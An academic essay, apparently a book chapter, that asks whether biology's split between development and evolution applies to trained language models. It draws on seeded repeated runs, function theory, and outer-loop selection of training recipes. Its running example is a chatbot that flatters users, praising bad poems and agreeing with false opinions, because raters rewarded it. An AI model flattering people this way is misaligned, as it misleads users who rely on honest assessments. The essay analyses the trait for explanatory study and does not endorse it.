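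If development and evolution were separate histories, each would help explain a trait such as flattery. A developmental account would show how far the trait depends on the individual's own experience, given what it inherited. We could ask, for example, whether a model that inherited a tendency to flatter would still need encouragement to show it. An evolutionary account would show what the alternatives were and why they did worse. Candid models would have left fewer descendants than flattering ones, whereas in a single training run no candid model ever lost to a flattering one.

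Biologists can also be wrong about one history without being wrong about the other, because the two are separate. If it turned out that song doesn't attract mates, they would still be right that young sparrows learn it from adults. But if an engineer is mistaken about what the raters were rewarding, the engineer's accounts of the flattery's development, function and history are all wrong.

Even the one history may be hard to interpret. Pretraining text contains plenty of kind praise for bad poems, so a model might learn to flatter from that text alone. It might also learn to flatter from the raters alone. If either is enough, removing only one would leave the flattery in place, just as clearing the leaves would have left the traveller in London. Birch's objection to the simple test applies here too, and both influences belong in the explanation.

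### Adaptation or by-product

A trait's present usefulness does not show that selection favoured it for that use. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the example of reading, which is extremely useful today but is probably a side effect of older mental abilities. They contrast it with the appendix, which is now a relic but evolved because it helped our distant ancestors. In 1979 Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists often accepted a story about what a trait had evolved for merely because it was plausible.

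Biologists can test such stories by comparing species. In 2014, Tim Caro and colleagues argued that zebras' stripes deter biting flies. They compared zebras with other members of the horse family and found that striped animals live where biting flies are active for much of the year. If stripes were a side effect of something all these animals share, the distribution of striped animals would not match that of the flies.

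Flattery could be a side effect too. Perhaps the raters wanted politeness, and becoming polite also led the model to flatter users. In a single run, both habits arose in the same weights during the same updates, and no related model has one without the other.

Unlike biologists, engineers have a record of the events. Suppose raters compared 10,000 pairs of answers about users' writing, each with a warm answer and a critical one, and 1,000 of the pairs concerned bad writing. If raters chose the warm answer in 800 of those 1,000 pairs, they rewarded flattery directly. If they chose it in only 300 of them, but in 8,500 of the 9,000 pairs about good writing, they rewarded accurate praise, and the flattery is a by-product of the model extending that praise to bad writing. Caro and colleagues would have had less need to compare species if they had had a similar record of every encounter between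 flies and the ancestors of zebras.

The record shows which answers the raters chose, but not which features of the answers mattered. The warm answers may also have been longer or more polite. Sober illustrated the problem with a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls will reach the bottom, even though the toy sorts by size. To tell from the results alone whether the toy sorts by size or color, someone has to try a small red ball or a large green one. A single training run with one set of ratings may never have included a comparable test.

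### Shared ancestry or independent origin

Birds and bats both have wings, but their last common ancestor had none, so flight evolved separately in each. Biologists infer this from a family tree built from many other characteristics. If a trait appears on distant branches, and most of the branches between them lack it, it probably arose more than once. Repeated origins in similar conditions are some of the best evidence that selection favoured a trait. The tree also prevents double counting. More than a thousand species of bat have wings, but together they count as one case of the evolution of flight.

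One training run has no branches, so we cannot count how often flattery arose independently. A family of models fine-tuned from one base model branches only after pretraining. If the base model already tended to flatter, a thousand flattering descendants still count as one case, just as the many species of bats count as one case of flight evolving.

Comparing models from separate pretraining runs is of limited help, because a habit they share may not have arisen independently. Two companies' chatbots may both flatter users because each company's raters rewarded flattery, in which case the habit has two independent origins. But the chatbots may instead have learned it from the same websites, or one may have trained on the other's answers. In those cases, they neither inherited the habit from a common ancestor's weights nor acquired it independently.

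A similar uncertainty arises within one model. A chatbot that praises bad poems may also agree with false opinions. Both habits could come from a single disposition, or training could have produced them separately. A biologist facing this question would look for a relative with one habit but not the other. Engineers can examine checkpoints to see whether the habits appeared at the same time, but habits with different causes can also appear together.

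### Innate or acquired

Biologists who raise a sparrow in silence remove its experience of song but keep its evolutionary history. Its ancestors sang and listened for thousands of generations, and their influence remains in its genes. The bird cannot have acquired any song it produces from hearing others. Cowbirds provide similar evidence without an experiment, because they seek out their own kind after growing up with foster parents of another species.

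In a training run, the same examples serve as both the ancestors' experience and the individual's. Suppose engineers remove all the flattery from the training text, and the new model does not flatter. They can conclude that flattery depends on those examples, but they can't tell whether it does so in the way a sparrow's song depends on its ancestors or in the way the song depends on the adults the sparrow hears, because nothing in the run distinguishes the two.

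To run a version of the biologists' test, engineers have to choose a starting point. They can test the base model before any rater has judged its answers, and if it already flatters, the habit came from pretraining. Or they can give the finished chatbot a poem with no hint that the user wants praise. Both tests help show when the habit arose and what triggers it. But flattery counts as acquired if we start from the random weights, and as innate if we start from the finished weights and look at a single conversation. A training run has no natural starting point equivalent to a sparrow's fertilised egg, which contains the results of evolution and none of the bird's own experience.

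### What flattery is for

A nose helps us breathe and holds up our glasses, but only breathing is its function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defends a version of the selected-effects theory, the most popular explanation of this difference. According to this theory, a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. If zebras evolved stripes because they deter flies, then deterring flies is a function of the stripes, and entertaining people on safari is not. The theory also allows for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function, because that depends on the history of arms, not on what this arm can do now.

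The theory oddly implies that if training selected flattery because it won approval, a chatbot that praises a bad poem is doing what its flattery is for. Its designers may have wanted honest advice and may call the flattery a fault, but that standard comes from their intentions, just as a can opener's function comes from the intentions of its makers. The theory gives flattery a function only if training is selection or something close to it.

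Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training is close enough to natural selection to give a system's features functions. Natural selection makes some traits more common in a population, while learning preserves or modifies the features of a single system. In both, features affect the environment, and feedback from the environment determines which features last. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, and that some things last because of their effects without having a function. For example, a leaking gas hose can go unmended because the fumes overcome each person who comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin therefore attributes functions only to processes such as natural selection and learning from feedback, which can build complex systems that bring about their results reliably.

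One objection is that training creates successful features more than it preserves them. In the toy network, training moved the weight towards 3 step by step. No weight near 3 existed until the updates produced it, so training could not have kept such a weight for having done better than others. On this objection, a trait that training shaped without competitors was never selected, even if it is useful.

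*Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury, 2008) describes a gardener who plants two varieties of tomato and abandons the one that does worse. The gardener then makes the soil more acid in one part of the garden and less acid in another, drops the change that harms the plants, and builds on the one that helps. Kingsbury designed this case to make learning look as much like selection as possible, and concludes that some learning is selection, but much of it is not. Gradient descent works like a gardener with a meter that shows how much acid the soil needs. This gardener can add that amount and grow equally good tomatoes without having tried and rejected anything.

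Sorting alone does not give a trait a function. Waves on a beach grind down soft rocks and leave hard ones, but nobody thinks the hardness is for resisting waves. Kingsbury explains that rocks do not reproduce, so no rock is hard because of what hardness did for an earlier rock. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe gradient descent as selection from an initial pool of random weight patterns, which amplifies the useful ones. They stress that this selection happens only once, because training cannot add new variation to what it has already built without disrupting it. If they are right, Kingsbury's argument implies that the surviving patterns, like the hardness of the rocks, have no function.

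Garson thinks the demand for reproduction is arbitrary. Brain cells do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry is more likely than a softer one to bring its father, and so cry that way more often. Garson counts both processes as sources of new functions. To rule out cases like the rocks, Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, requires a trait to last longer or reproduce more than others in the same population. He defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing.

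Flattery that arises in reinforcement learning can meet this requirement if we treat the model's possible answers as the population. Suppose the model writes four answers about the poem, and GRPO scores each one against the group's average. If the flattering answer gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, its score is about 1.7. If two of the others also get 1, its score falls to about 0.6. The flattering answer scores about three times as high when it is the only one rewarded, so the answers affect one another's chances.

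Flattery that the model learned in pretraining is harder to assign a function. The training text contained praise whether or not the model had ever produced any, so praise did not become more probable because of anything the model's earlier praise had done. The induction circuit raises the same difficulty, although people who study it naturally describe it as a device for completing repeated phrases. On Garson's account, the circuit would have that function only if it had outlasted rivals inside the network, and nobody has shown that it did.

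Some philosophers, including Gerhard Schlosser and Matteo Mossio, think that functions do not require selection. In their view, a trait has a function if its past effects helped it persist through the right sort of feedback loop. The induction circuit probably qualifies, since it lowered the loss and later updates strengthened it. But such a theory must define "the right sort" narrowly enough to exclude the leaking hose. Whether most of a pretrained model's abilities have functions therefore depends on a general disagreement about functions, which learning more about the model will not resolve.

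### Goals, and the loss of a second standard

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has a function but no goal. To have a goal, a system must have learned to produce some of its outputs because of what they make possible later. Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can teach a system to do this, but supervised learning, in which each example comes with its correct answer, cannot. When a program learns to label photographs, its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

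Butlin's main example of reinforcement learning is Q-learning, which an influential program used to learn Atari games. The program estimates the long-term value, Q, of each action, a, in each situation, s. After every action, it corrects its estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose that in some game fetching a key earns nothing, and opening a door with it then earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half of the difference. In the first game, the value of opening the door rises to 5. In the second, the difference for fetching the key is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. The program now tends to fetch the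 key because of what the key leads to.

A pretrained language model has no goals in this sense, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning might give it some, but Butlin's reasoning suggests that how far ahead those goals extend depends on what is scored during training. If training scores one answer at a time, a flattering first sentence could become more common because it leads to a better-liked answer. Training would have to score whole series of conversations for the sentence to become more common because it brings the user back the next day.

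History matters on this account even when two systems behave identically. Butlin argues that a system trained by supervised learning to copy an agent is not itself an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the consequences of its actions. So if one chatbot learned to flatter from raters, and a second learned to by copying the first one's answers, they might write the same praise for different reasons, since the second was rewarded only for matching a text.

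An animal's evolution and its own learning set two standards, which may conflict. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets that taste good but slowly harm it. The bird is succeeding by the standard of its learning, because the pellets are rewarding, but failing by the standard that shaped its sense of taste, which helped its ancestors find nourishing food. A biologist can explain the mistake by the difference between these standards. If raters rewarded a chatbot's flattery, however, its training history contains no deeper standard by which the flattery is a mistake. Pretraining did set a different standard, predicting text, but flattering a user isn't a failure to predict text. We can still call the flattery harmful or contrary to the designers' wishes, but we can't explain it as a conflict between what the model learned and what it evolved to do.

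### Biologists dispute the separation too

Perhaps trained models only expose a weakness that the distinction between development and evolution always had. Kevin Laland and colleagues argued in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011) that Mayr's division of causes into proximate and ultimate hides how living animals steer evolution. The peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred such tails. Their preference is a proximate cause of whom they mate with, but it also creates the selection on the tail and evolves along with it. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation.

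In *Developmental Systems and Evolutionary Explanation* (1994), Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray argued that an organism inherits everything that reliably helps to rebuild its life cycle, including genes, nests, parental care and the songs of older birds. In their view, genes have no special role as a program for the result, so there is no principled way to divide traits into those that come from the genes and those that come from the environment. They held that the whole life cycle evolves.

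Erden and Faltings draw on a third criticism, from evolutionary developmental biology. The standard theory of the 20th century explained how selection sorts variants but not how genes produce bodies. Later experiments showed how much that left out. Biologists produced fairly complete eyes on the wings of fruit flies by changing the pathways that control eye development. In a developing limb, other tissues form around the early bone and skin, so evolution can alter the skeleton without having to alter everything else separately. Selection can only sort the variants that development produces, and development produces some much more readily than others.

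These criticisms considerably weaken the complaint about innate and acquired traits. If biologists should never have divided traits this way, we lose nothing by being unable to do so for a model. Griffiths and Gray would rather ask which resources make a difference to a trait and when, and engineers can investigate that more easily in a network than biologists can in a bird. The third criticism also makes by-products harder to identify in animals, since one change in development can alter several traits at once. In that respect, animals are more like networks than the older theory implied.

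The other explanations are still lost. Reciprocal causation requires two processes that influence each other, and a training run has only a single series of updates. Laland and colleagues can describe how a peahen's choice of mate and the spread of long tails over many generations affect each other only because they can tell the two apart. Griffiths and Gray still explain evolution by populations of life cycles in which some variants outlast others.

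Critics of the old separation also rely on comparisons that a single training run does not allow. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar as they grow up, but many people whose ancestors kept cattle do not, because dairying, a learned practice, changed which genes selection favoured. Biologists are confident of this partly because herding peoples in Europe and East Africa carry different mutations with the same effect, so the trait must have arisen more than once under similar conditions. With only one people and one mutation to study, they would have found it much harder to rule out an accident of ancestry.

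## Can repeated runs and an outer loop bring the distinction back?

Engineers can train many models in the same way, which gives a trait the chance to arise more than once, as the ability to digest milk in adulthood did among herding peoples. They can also change how models start or learn from one run to the next, which creates a history across runs in addition to the one within each run. Each method recovers some of the explanations that a single run cannot support.

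### Norms of reaction

Biologists can separate the causes of a trait with a norm of reaction, which Lewontin described in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*. It is a table or graph of what one genotype develops into in each environment. In fruit flies, the mutation Ultrabar cuts the number of light-receptor cells in the eye to about 100, and Ultrabar flies have smaller eyes than normal flies at every temperature. The mutation Infrabar also makes the eye smaller, but it responds to temperature in the opposite way. The two mutations' lines on the graph cross, so which mutation leaves a fly with more cells depends on the temperature.

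Even flies with the same genes and surroundings differ by chance, which Lewontin called developmental noise.

In training, the recipe (the network's layout and the training method) can stand for the genotype, the data for the temperature, and the random seed for developmental noise. Suppose engineers train 20 models with different seeds for each combination of two recipes and two sets of training text, and record how often the models praise weak poems.

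| | Text with little praise | Text with much praise |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 10% | 60% |
| Recipe B | 30% | 40% |

Here recipe A produces less flattery than recipe B on the first text and more on the second. The recipe's effect depends on the data, so it makes no sense to attribute a fixed share of the flattery to the recipe.

The spread within each group of 20 shows how much the habit depends on chance. If every model in the 60 percent group praises between 55 and 65 percent of the poems, the recipe and the data explain the habit well. If some praise nearly all of them and others almost none, the difference must come from events in the individual runs.

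These models also start from separate random weights, so a habit they share arose 20 separate times. Engineers could also vary the ratings between groups, for instance by making the warm answers shorter than the critical ones. This would help separate the effect of warmth from that of length, just as trying a small red ball in Sober's toy would separate size from color.

### Which traits recur

The best-known repeated runs of language models extend the Pythia family. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run made 143,000 updates on the same collection of English text, but the seeds changed the starting weights and the order and grouping of the documents.

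The runs mostly developed alike. Linguistic information, such as parts of speech, built up in the networks between about 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Average accuracy on test questions was also similar across seeds, except that two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in their loss and ended up clearly worse than the rest. Someone training only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an unusual one.

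Models with similar averages still gave many different answers. The researchers measured agreement between models with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean two models give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the Pythia seeds gave to the next token. The models became much more alike up to about update 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about update 2,000, as they began to use context, although all kept improving at prediction. By the end of training they agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs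 and adjectives. On rare tokens they agreed less than they had before training.

Even a mistake can recur across training runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a task with a repeated name, on which models temporarily do worse than chance. All nine of the 160-million-weight models it tested went through this dip, though accuracy at the lowest point was 14.7 percent in one run and 36.3 percent in another. Replacing the second mention of the name moved all nine towards the right answer, so the dip seems to have the same cause in each run.

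Fine-tuning can produce one trait reliably and leave another to chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with three seeds to make a model reason in Greek. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, but they left out the required answer line on 3 to 41 percent of problems, depending on the seed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), by contrast, political preferences varied little across three seeds.

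### Which traits depend on chance

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks, some models of the same size trained from different random seeds succeed while others fail, with few in between. Suppose three of ten small models score 90 percent and the other seven score 10. The average is 34 percent, but no model scores close to that. If eight of ten larger models succeed, a researcher who trains one model of each size could easily mistake the higher probability of success for a sudden breakthrough.

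*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects these jumps to events within a run. In Pythia models trained with ten seeds at each size, an ability appeared abruptly when the model learned an attention pattern that the task required. The recipe and the data explain how often this happens across runs, but explaining whether it happened in a particular run requires that run's history.

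Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how large such differences can be. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 numbered cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

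The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent, compared with 6 percent for guessing. Sixty-two of them scored above 20.5 percent, which the researchers took as evidence of real generalisation. When the pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, none of 30 fine-tuning runs scored above that level. So the data determined whether models could succeed, and chance strongly affected which ones did.

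A seed fixes both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. To separate their effects, Yang and Park trained a model on every combination of starting weights and data order from ten original models. The best original model scored 41 percent, but models with its starting weights and other data orders averaged 15 percent, and models with its data order and other starting weights averaged 18 percent. As with the crossing lines for fly eyes, the effect of each factor depended on the other.

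*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found something similar in the losses of models with 300 million weights. Changing only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. If the two were independent effects that simply added up, changing both would give

√(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105

The measured value was 0.0082, but these figures are rough because each condition had only five models. Either kind of change seems enough to produce most of the spread. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) likewise found that the two kinds of change affected behaviour on unfamiliar data about equally, and that neither affected accuracy on familiar data.

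Training may also involve noise that a seed does not control. Three Pythia models were supposed to have the same data order as the original but different starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that their starting weights were also the same. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models that had seen the data in another order. Yang and Park trained only one model per combination, so some of the interaction they found may be noise of this kind. The three Pythia models are also among the nine with the temporary dip, but the dip also appeared in runs whose starting weights did differ.

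Repeated runs therefore recover much of the distinction. Researchers can count how often a trait arose independently and separate what a recipe usually produces from what happened once. But the models are like genetically identical flies in separate vials. They have no offspring and there is no selection among them, so comparing them cannot explain why the recipe is the way it is.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

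Explaining the recipe requires something to change between runs as well as within them. Grimmer describes such a scheme as two loops.

The inner loop is an ordinary training run. It begins with starting weights, θ₀, and a learning rule, A, which repeatedly changes the weights to improve performance, L:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηₙP∇L(θₙ)

This is gradient descent with the sign reversed, because L measures success instead of error. The learning rate, ηₙ, can vary from step to step, and the matrix P can make some weights easier to change than others.

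When the run ends, the outer loop discards the trained weights. It then changes θ₀ or A in light of how the run went, and the next run begins from the new starting point. These are the changes that Grimmer counts as evolutionary, because they build up over a series of networks. One way to score a run is to add up performance at every step:

M(θ₀, A) = Σ L(θₙ)

With this score, a network that learns early beats one that reaches the same final level late.

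Grimmer derives the score from a model of young birds that have to recognise predators. Each mistake kills the bird with probability ε, and birds that survive all the attacks can breed. If ε is 5 percent, a slow learner that makes 40 mistakes has a 13 percent chance of surviving (0.95⁴⁰), while a fast learner that makes 10 has a 60 percent chance. Both may be equally skilled as adults. The predators change from one generation to the next, so no bird can inherit a complete list of them.

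Selection for fast learning is one part of the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning on evolution. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney objects that computer scientists often forget the other part, which is that instinct tends to replace learning in stable conditions. Learning helps when a behaviour is new, because an animal born with nearly the right behaviour can learn the rest, so evolution can proceed in smaller steps. But learning also takes time and energy, and it can be dangerous, as when an animal learns about snakes by trial and error.

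Turney also stresses that none of this is Lamarckian. Animals that stretch their necks to reach leaves pass on the ability to stretch, but not their stretched necks. Over many generations, selection may favour animals born with longer necks. Similarly, Grimmer's outer loop passes on starting weights and a learning rule, while the reset acts as Weismann's barrier and keeps the weights a network acquired in its run from being inherited.

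An outer loop can also bring back the second standard of success that a single run lacks. In one of Turney's programs, each individual learned to classify examples accurately, but selection favoured those whose classifications cost the least. An individual could therefore meet the standard for learning but fail the one for selection, like the bird that eats harmful red pellets.

An outer loop does not have to involve selection, though. The simplest version in Grimmer's scheme keeps a single set of starting weights and moves it along the gradient of M after each run. Development and evolution are then separate histories, but both proceed by transformation. Grimmer's derivation, described earlier, shows that an evolving lineage can follow a similar path. Selection, however, needs variants to sort, and only a population of different starting points provides them.

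### Evolving a network's starting weights

A 2026 preprint in the journal eLife, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, describes an outer loop with a population of networks. In each generation, the program briefly trains every network by gradient descent, then scores it. It chooses parents from the three best. Their offspring inherit the weights the parents had before training, plus small random changes.

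The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained only by gradient descent, or only by an ordinary genetic algorithm, lasted all 1,000. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. But when the researchers tested the networks on many random pole positions, the evolved networks' choices to push left or right matched those of the successful networks more often than chance.

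The second task was to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. The evolved networks again did not improve, even after 4,000 generations. Yet with further training by gradient descent, they reached a fixed standard after an average of 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals first and birds from fish later, but the most evolved networks showed no such order.

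Gradient descent explains how a network learned about canaries. It needed only 148 passes because of the earlier generations, and a single run could not explain that.

The journal's two reviewers had serious doubts about the experiment. One asked how much of the effect came from selection, and proposed a comparison with networks that go through repeated cycles of brief training and random changes. Those networks would pass on their trained weights, unlike the ones in the experiment, so choosing the parents at random would be a closer test of selection's effect. The reviewer also thought it implausible for animals to inherit a precise value for every connection, and pointed out that evolution prepares them for many tasks instead of one.

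The other reviewer suspected the results depended heavily on the settings. The program gave each network 100 passes of training per generation, and the evolved networks later succeeded after 148, so slightly longer training might have changed the outcome. Evolution might also have pushed apart the networks' representations of all the items, which would make any later task of this kind easier without teaching the networks anything about plants or animals. The reviewer also said the method was not new. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had combined evolution with learning in 1987 without passing on what individuals learned, and later researchers had evolved starting weights for networks that then trained by gradient descent.

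### Developers as the outer loop

Companies already vary their training recipes between runs, keep the variations that work and copy one another's successes, as Rahwan and colleagues described for machines in general. Each new pretraining run usually starts from random weights, so mainly the recipe and the data carry over from one run to the next.

The choice of training data is an example of this sorting. Because large runs are expensive, developers often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train the large model on the dataset that did best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice with 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds. In about 80 percent of dataset pairs, the dataset that did better in models with 150 million weights also did better in models with a billion.

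This cycle has variation, differences in success and inheritance, so it meets the conditions for selection better than a training run does. It can also explain things that a run cannot. Suppose companies keep using human raters because chatbots trained that way attract more customers. The flattery then has two separate histories, as a sparrow's song does. The raters' choices explain how one chatbot came to flatter, and the customers' choices explain why so many companies use a method that produces flattery.

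Luck also affects the sorting, an effect biologists would call drift. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. If one dataset is truly better than another by 1 point, both have that spread, and the results follow a bell curve, then a comparison with one model each picks the worse dataset about 36 percent of the time. With three models each, it still does so about 27 percent of the time.

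Human foresight makes the cycle less like natural selection. Engineers choose variations that they expect to work, so some of the improvement comes from their reasoning rather than from selection. They can also choose a recipe for how they expect it to perform in a model that does not yet exist, by extending the trend from several smaller sizes. Natural selection cannot favour a variant for its future success. However, none of the eight methods of extending trends that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions, for the same amount of computing, than ranking small models of one size.

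Reusing trained weights changes the cycle more fundamentally. If a company builds its next chatbot by fine-tuning the last one, the weights are not reset and the inner loop continues. A new model that starts from random weights can also inherit traits an older model acquired, if it trains on that model's answers. The two histories are therefore easiest to tell apart when developers start again from random weights and keep old models' output out of the training data, and they merge as developers reuse more of what earlier models learned.

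Developers also design much of the training recipe themselves. Grimmer notes that engineers normally write the learning rule by hand, often choosing Adam or stochastic gradient descent, whereas evolution had to produce how animals learn. Byrnes took this as a reason to put engineers in the role of evolution, but a rule that someone worked out from principles has a different explanation from one that survived because its rivals did worse.

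### Runs too large to repeat

Both remedies are easiest to apply to small models. *PolyPythias* stops at 410 million weights because larger models would have been too expensive to train. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied models of up to 3 billion weights, and its main experiments at that size used about 1.07 trillion tokens. The researchers had the resources to run three seeds only for the setup that mattered most to their conclusions. A single Qwen2.5 model was trained on up to 17 times as many tokens, so repeating its pretraining ten times would take far more computing power than most researchers have.

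Small models predict some things about larger ones. van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much linguistic information models contained during training, and the curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. But the unstable runs appeared only at the largest size. Fehlauer and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model became more alike again late in training for larger models, but never for the smallest. Small models may therefore exaggerate how much a large model's behaviour depends on chance.

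Chance still matters as models grow. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found large differences between random seeds on many benchmarks, even when the data order was the same.

Model size can also change which recipe is best. In about a fifth of the pairs of datasets that Magnusson and colleagues compared, the dataset that did better in the small models did worse in the large ones. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, but others may be real, like the crossing lines for Ultrabar and Infrabar. A developer who tests recipes only on small models can't detect such a reversal, just as a biologist who raises both kinds of fly at a single temperature can't see that the lines cross.
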